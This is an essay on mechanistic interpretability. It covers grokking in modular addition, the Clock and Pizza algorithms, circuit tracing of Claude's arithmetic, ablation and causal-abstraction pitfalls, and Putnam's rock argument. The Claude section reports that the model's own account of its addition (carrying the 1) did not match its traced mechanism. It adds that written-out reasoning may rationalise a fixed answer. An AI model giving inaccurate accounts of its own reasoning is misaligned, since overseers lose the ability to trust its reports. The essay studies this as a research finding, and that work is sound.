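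A network's reports are unlikely to settle whether it feels pain. A man usually says that his tooth hurts because something is wrong with his tooth, and he could have a toothache without having read about one. A language model may produce the same sentence because people wrote similar sentences in its training text. Researchers might find out whether the model merely repeated familiar phrases or reported some internal state by tracing the activations that led to the sentence. They would then know what the sentence depended on, but not whether the model felt pain.

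## How much of the mechanism inside trained networks has been recovered?

Researchers have worked out how a few small networks perform their entire task, and how some large ones answer particular questions. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to use a trained network's weights and activations to recover the algorithm it runs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most studies address only parts of this goal, such as finding where a network represents a certain feature of its input. One of the most complete explanations so far is of a network that does an unusual kind of addition.

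### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is how we add hours on a clock. Four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 plus 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

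Their main network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single layer and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the sums it was trained on right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the sums it hadn't seen rose to nearly 100%, which is an example of grokking.

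The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by adding their angles. If we space the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, each is about 3.19° from the next, which puts 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. Their angles add up to 401.4°, a full turn plus 41.4°, which is the position of 13.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, then combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

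- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the total angle. The score is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't.

On this circle, 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles on which consecutive numbers are further apart. On the first, each number is 14 steps of 3.19° from the next, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps. The network adds up the scores from all five. If we count the circles equally, three of the candidates for 55 + 71 score as follows:

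| Candidate | 14 steps | 35 steps | 41 steps | 42 steps | 52 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first circle alone can barely tell 21 from 13, but the second rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected something like this because the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. They then tested whether these waves mattered to the output by altering the network's computation. When they removed any one of the five circles from the final scores, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept the five circles and removed everything else, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they replaced the activation of each of 433 hidden units with a value calculated from the sines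 and cosines of a single circle, the network still got every sum right that it had before. When they removed the ten combinations of hidden units that the output depends on (a sine and a cosine for each circle), the network did worse than random guessing.

Green complained that nobody could say what unit 123 of a connectionist network was for. In this network, most hidden units help with the calculation on one particular circle.

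Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers explain the sudden improvement during training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five circles and without them. The circles started to matter after about 1,400 rounds, long before the network got better at new sums. From about 9,400 rounds, the network lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped. The training procedure constantly shrank the weights, which favoured the circles because they needed smaller weights than memorising did.

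According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues used the competition between the two solutions to predict an effect called ungrokking, which they then confirmed. A network that has learned the general method can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. Researchers can therefore explain some of the surprises of training, but Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a sudden improvement will come.

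*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The researchers can now explain why the network adds correctly, whether or not it understands addition.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can add correctly without using this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, learned the method above, which they call the Clock. In the second, they disabled attention, the part of a transformer that uses the inputs to determine how much each one contributes. Attention makes it easy for a network to multiply one quantity by another, as the Clock's trigonometric rules require. The second network still learned to add perfectly, but it used a different method, which they call the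 Pizza.

A clock face shows how the Pizza works. The method uses the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers being added. For 12 and 1, 11 and 2, or 10 and 3, which all add up to 1 o'clock, the midpoints lie on a single line through the centre of the clock. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

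The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8, and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and are easy to confuse. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

This weakness let the researchers tell the two methods apart. A Pizza network should give the correct answer a lower score when the midpoint is near the centre, whereas a Clock network's score shouldn't depend on how far apart the numbers are. When they isolated single circles in the second network, a formula for the Pizza accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they restored attention gradually, networks switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock.

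The two networks are a much clearer case of multiple realizability than any pair of brains, because researchers can write down both methods and measure which one a network uses. They also support Coltheart's warning that a network may not do a task the way people do. Both networks added perfectly, but a fairly small change in design changed the method.

Most of the networks in these experiments used neither method in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers clearly arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for what counted as a circle, so some of the others may have come close. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left to analyze later.

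### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also learn to add, although nobody trains them only for that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a second network to reproduce the activity of Claude's hidden units from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then trace which features influenced which others in producing the answer to a given question.

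Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 produced an estimate of around 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 determined that the sum ended in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers interpreted the features by plotting when each was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and tested their account by suppressing some features in Claude itself.

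They also asked Claude how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, and Claude's training text contains many explanations of it. But the features showed no sign of carrying. Apparently Claude had learned to add and to explain addition separately.

People can be wrong about their own reasoning too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. Shah and colleagues point out that this reasoning may justify an answer that was already fixed or leave out what determined it, so it cannot replace an account of the model's mechanism.

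Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it missed part of the calculation. They also acknowledged that it didn't explain how attention selects what to draw on, and that the second network might reach the same result as Claude in a different way, which is why the tests on Claude itself matter. Working out how the model answers one short question could take a person hours, so nobody can study a whole model this way.

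### Which units are necessary?

Removing part of a model can be misleading even when the effect is large. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, asked a language model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The answer was Scar, the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 units, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 24%, compared with 91% when Goodfire removed 18 random units instead.

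*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested what such a result means, using smaller models and groups of 12 units. In one experiment, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting the chosen units to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The model depended on the chosen units for something unrelated to the subject, even though this drop looks like good evidence that they store facts about capitals. Giving them the values they had on a different question about capitals changed almost nothing, because their activity hardly varied from question to question.

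The second experiment used riddles with two steps, like Goodfire's. To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba as the main character. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 units from a run on only the first step into a run on the whole riddle. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the result of the first step. Copying random units never had this effect. The 12 units responded to the content of the question, but copying their activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model.

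Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 units. Copying the whole group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and copying just a few units was usually enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no units in common could each change the answer alone. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. But it is a good reason not to call a group of units *the* mechanism just because changing it changes the answer.

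### How many explanations fit one network?

In a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

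They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right outputs when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms, looked for units that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

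The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but many explanations usually remained.

Some of these alternatives exist because the network has redundant parts. Suppose a circuit has two ways of detecting M, the state in which at least two of three neurons fire. One part counts the firing neurons, the other checks each pair, and the output fires if either part detects M. Either part would work alone, so two researchers could each isolate one and think they had found the mechanism. Both would be partly right, but the full explanation includes both parts. Researchers have found similar backups in language models, where some components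 take over when others stop working.

Other alternatives arise because researchers can label activations in different ways. Imagine a unit whose activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes AND if we count only 0.9 as "on", but OR if we count anything above 0.2. We can't determine the right threshold from the unit alone, so we have to look at what later units do with its activation.

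Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Any explanation that works will do for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR needs a way to choose among them. They doubt that picking the simplest explanation is enough. It would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more unit.

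Listing every circuit in a large model is impossible, but large models also seem to have more than one circuit for the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. These differences are less worrying if the circuits do the same thing, because a description of one particular set of connections may then be more detailed than an explanation of the mechanism needs to be.

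### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Many researchers test their explanations by causal abstraction, which requires that changing a step in a simple algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For example, the natural next word after "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" is "Anna". An algorithm might find it by recording whether the giver was named first or second, then choosing the other person. If we replace this record with one from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes to "Ben". To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, a researcher copies the part of the model's activity thought to hold the record from the other sentence to the original one, and checks whether the model's answer also changes to "Ben".

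Researchers first have to find the part of the network that corresponds to the record. It may be spread over many units, so they use a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new variables, one group of which is supposed to hold the record. They swap that group's values and convert everything back to activations. They usually allow only linear mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

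Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used small neural networks as mappings instead of linear ones, and trained them to make the two kinds of intervention agree. On sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, the agreement reached 100% even for untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million weights only began to get such sentences right after about 3,000 training steps, but with a powerful enough mapping, the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. With linear mappings, the agreement roughly followed the model's ability.

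An untrained model can't determine who should get the coin, but its activations still carry scrambled information about the words in the sentence. A powerful mapping can learn to unscramble and rearrange that information so that the swaps give the right results. Success then shows what the mapping learned, and very little about the model.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, if we allow every possible mapping between them. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, which don't solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments.

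### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had already encountered this problem in another form. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states.

Suppose a program goes from "on" to "off" and back to "on". A rock's atoms are always moving, so the rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment. Call three successive states *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. If we define "on" as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and "off" as *r*₂, the rock has gone through the same steps as the program. We could do this for any program by including more of the rock's states in the definitions. If that were enough to run a program, saying that the brain runs one would be uninformative.

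David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold for what would happen under other conditions. We can't infer from the rock's three states what it would have done if the program had started in "off". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the point with multiplication. A machine that gives 9 for 3 × 3 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answers for other numbers. Chalmers also required the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the corresponding ways, as described in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

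Putnam's rock fails both requirements. Sutter and colleagues' mappings are harder to dismiss because they pass tests that change a variable and check what happens. They satisfy at least part of Chalmers's first requirement, even for a network that can't do the task. Whether they satisfy the second depends on what we count as a part. A powerful mapping can mix all of a layer's units together, and the parts it produces may not correspond to anything that the next layer processes separately.

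Chalmers's first requirement raises a further difficulty for the view that a mind is a computation. Whether a machine is multiplying depends partly on what it would have done with other numbers, but a person's pain seems to depend only on what is happening in them at the time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* argues that this difficulty would remain even if philosophers agreed on what it takes to implement a computation.

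### Which mappings to allow

The strictest option is to require each variable in the algorithm to correspond to its own set of units. That rules out many implausible mappings but also some real mechanisms, because trained networks often spread a feature over units that represent other features too.

Linear mappings are a compromise. The next layer could easily read whatever they find, as with linear decoders of brain activity. But they would miss anything represented in other ways, and there is good evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly. Even linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend them only when researchers have reason to think the features they seek are linear.

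A third option is to test the mapping on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the agreement was poor. A real variable for "the giver was named first" should work for Carla and David as well as for Anna and Ben. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about which mappings to accept are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new cases seems the most promising restriction, because it doesn't require us to know beforehand how a network stores information. It is also useful to try the same type of mapping on an untrained network, because if it works equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

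Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a circuit should account for the parts it leaves out. In the circuit with two ways of detecting M, a researcher who had found only the counting part would have to show that the rest made no difference to the output. If she silenced the counting part, the output would continue, and she would know to look for the other way of detecting M.

The account of modular addition meets these standards well. The sines and cosines are linear combinations of the network's activations, and the same short formulas cover all 12,769 sums, including the 70% left out of training. Nanda and colleagues also removed everything the formulas don't describe, and the network's performance improved. The account of Claude's addition is less secure because it relies on a second trained network, which is a kind of mapping. The suppression tests on Claude support the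 two paths, but the researchers can't yet remove everything outside those paths and show that Claude still adds.
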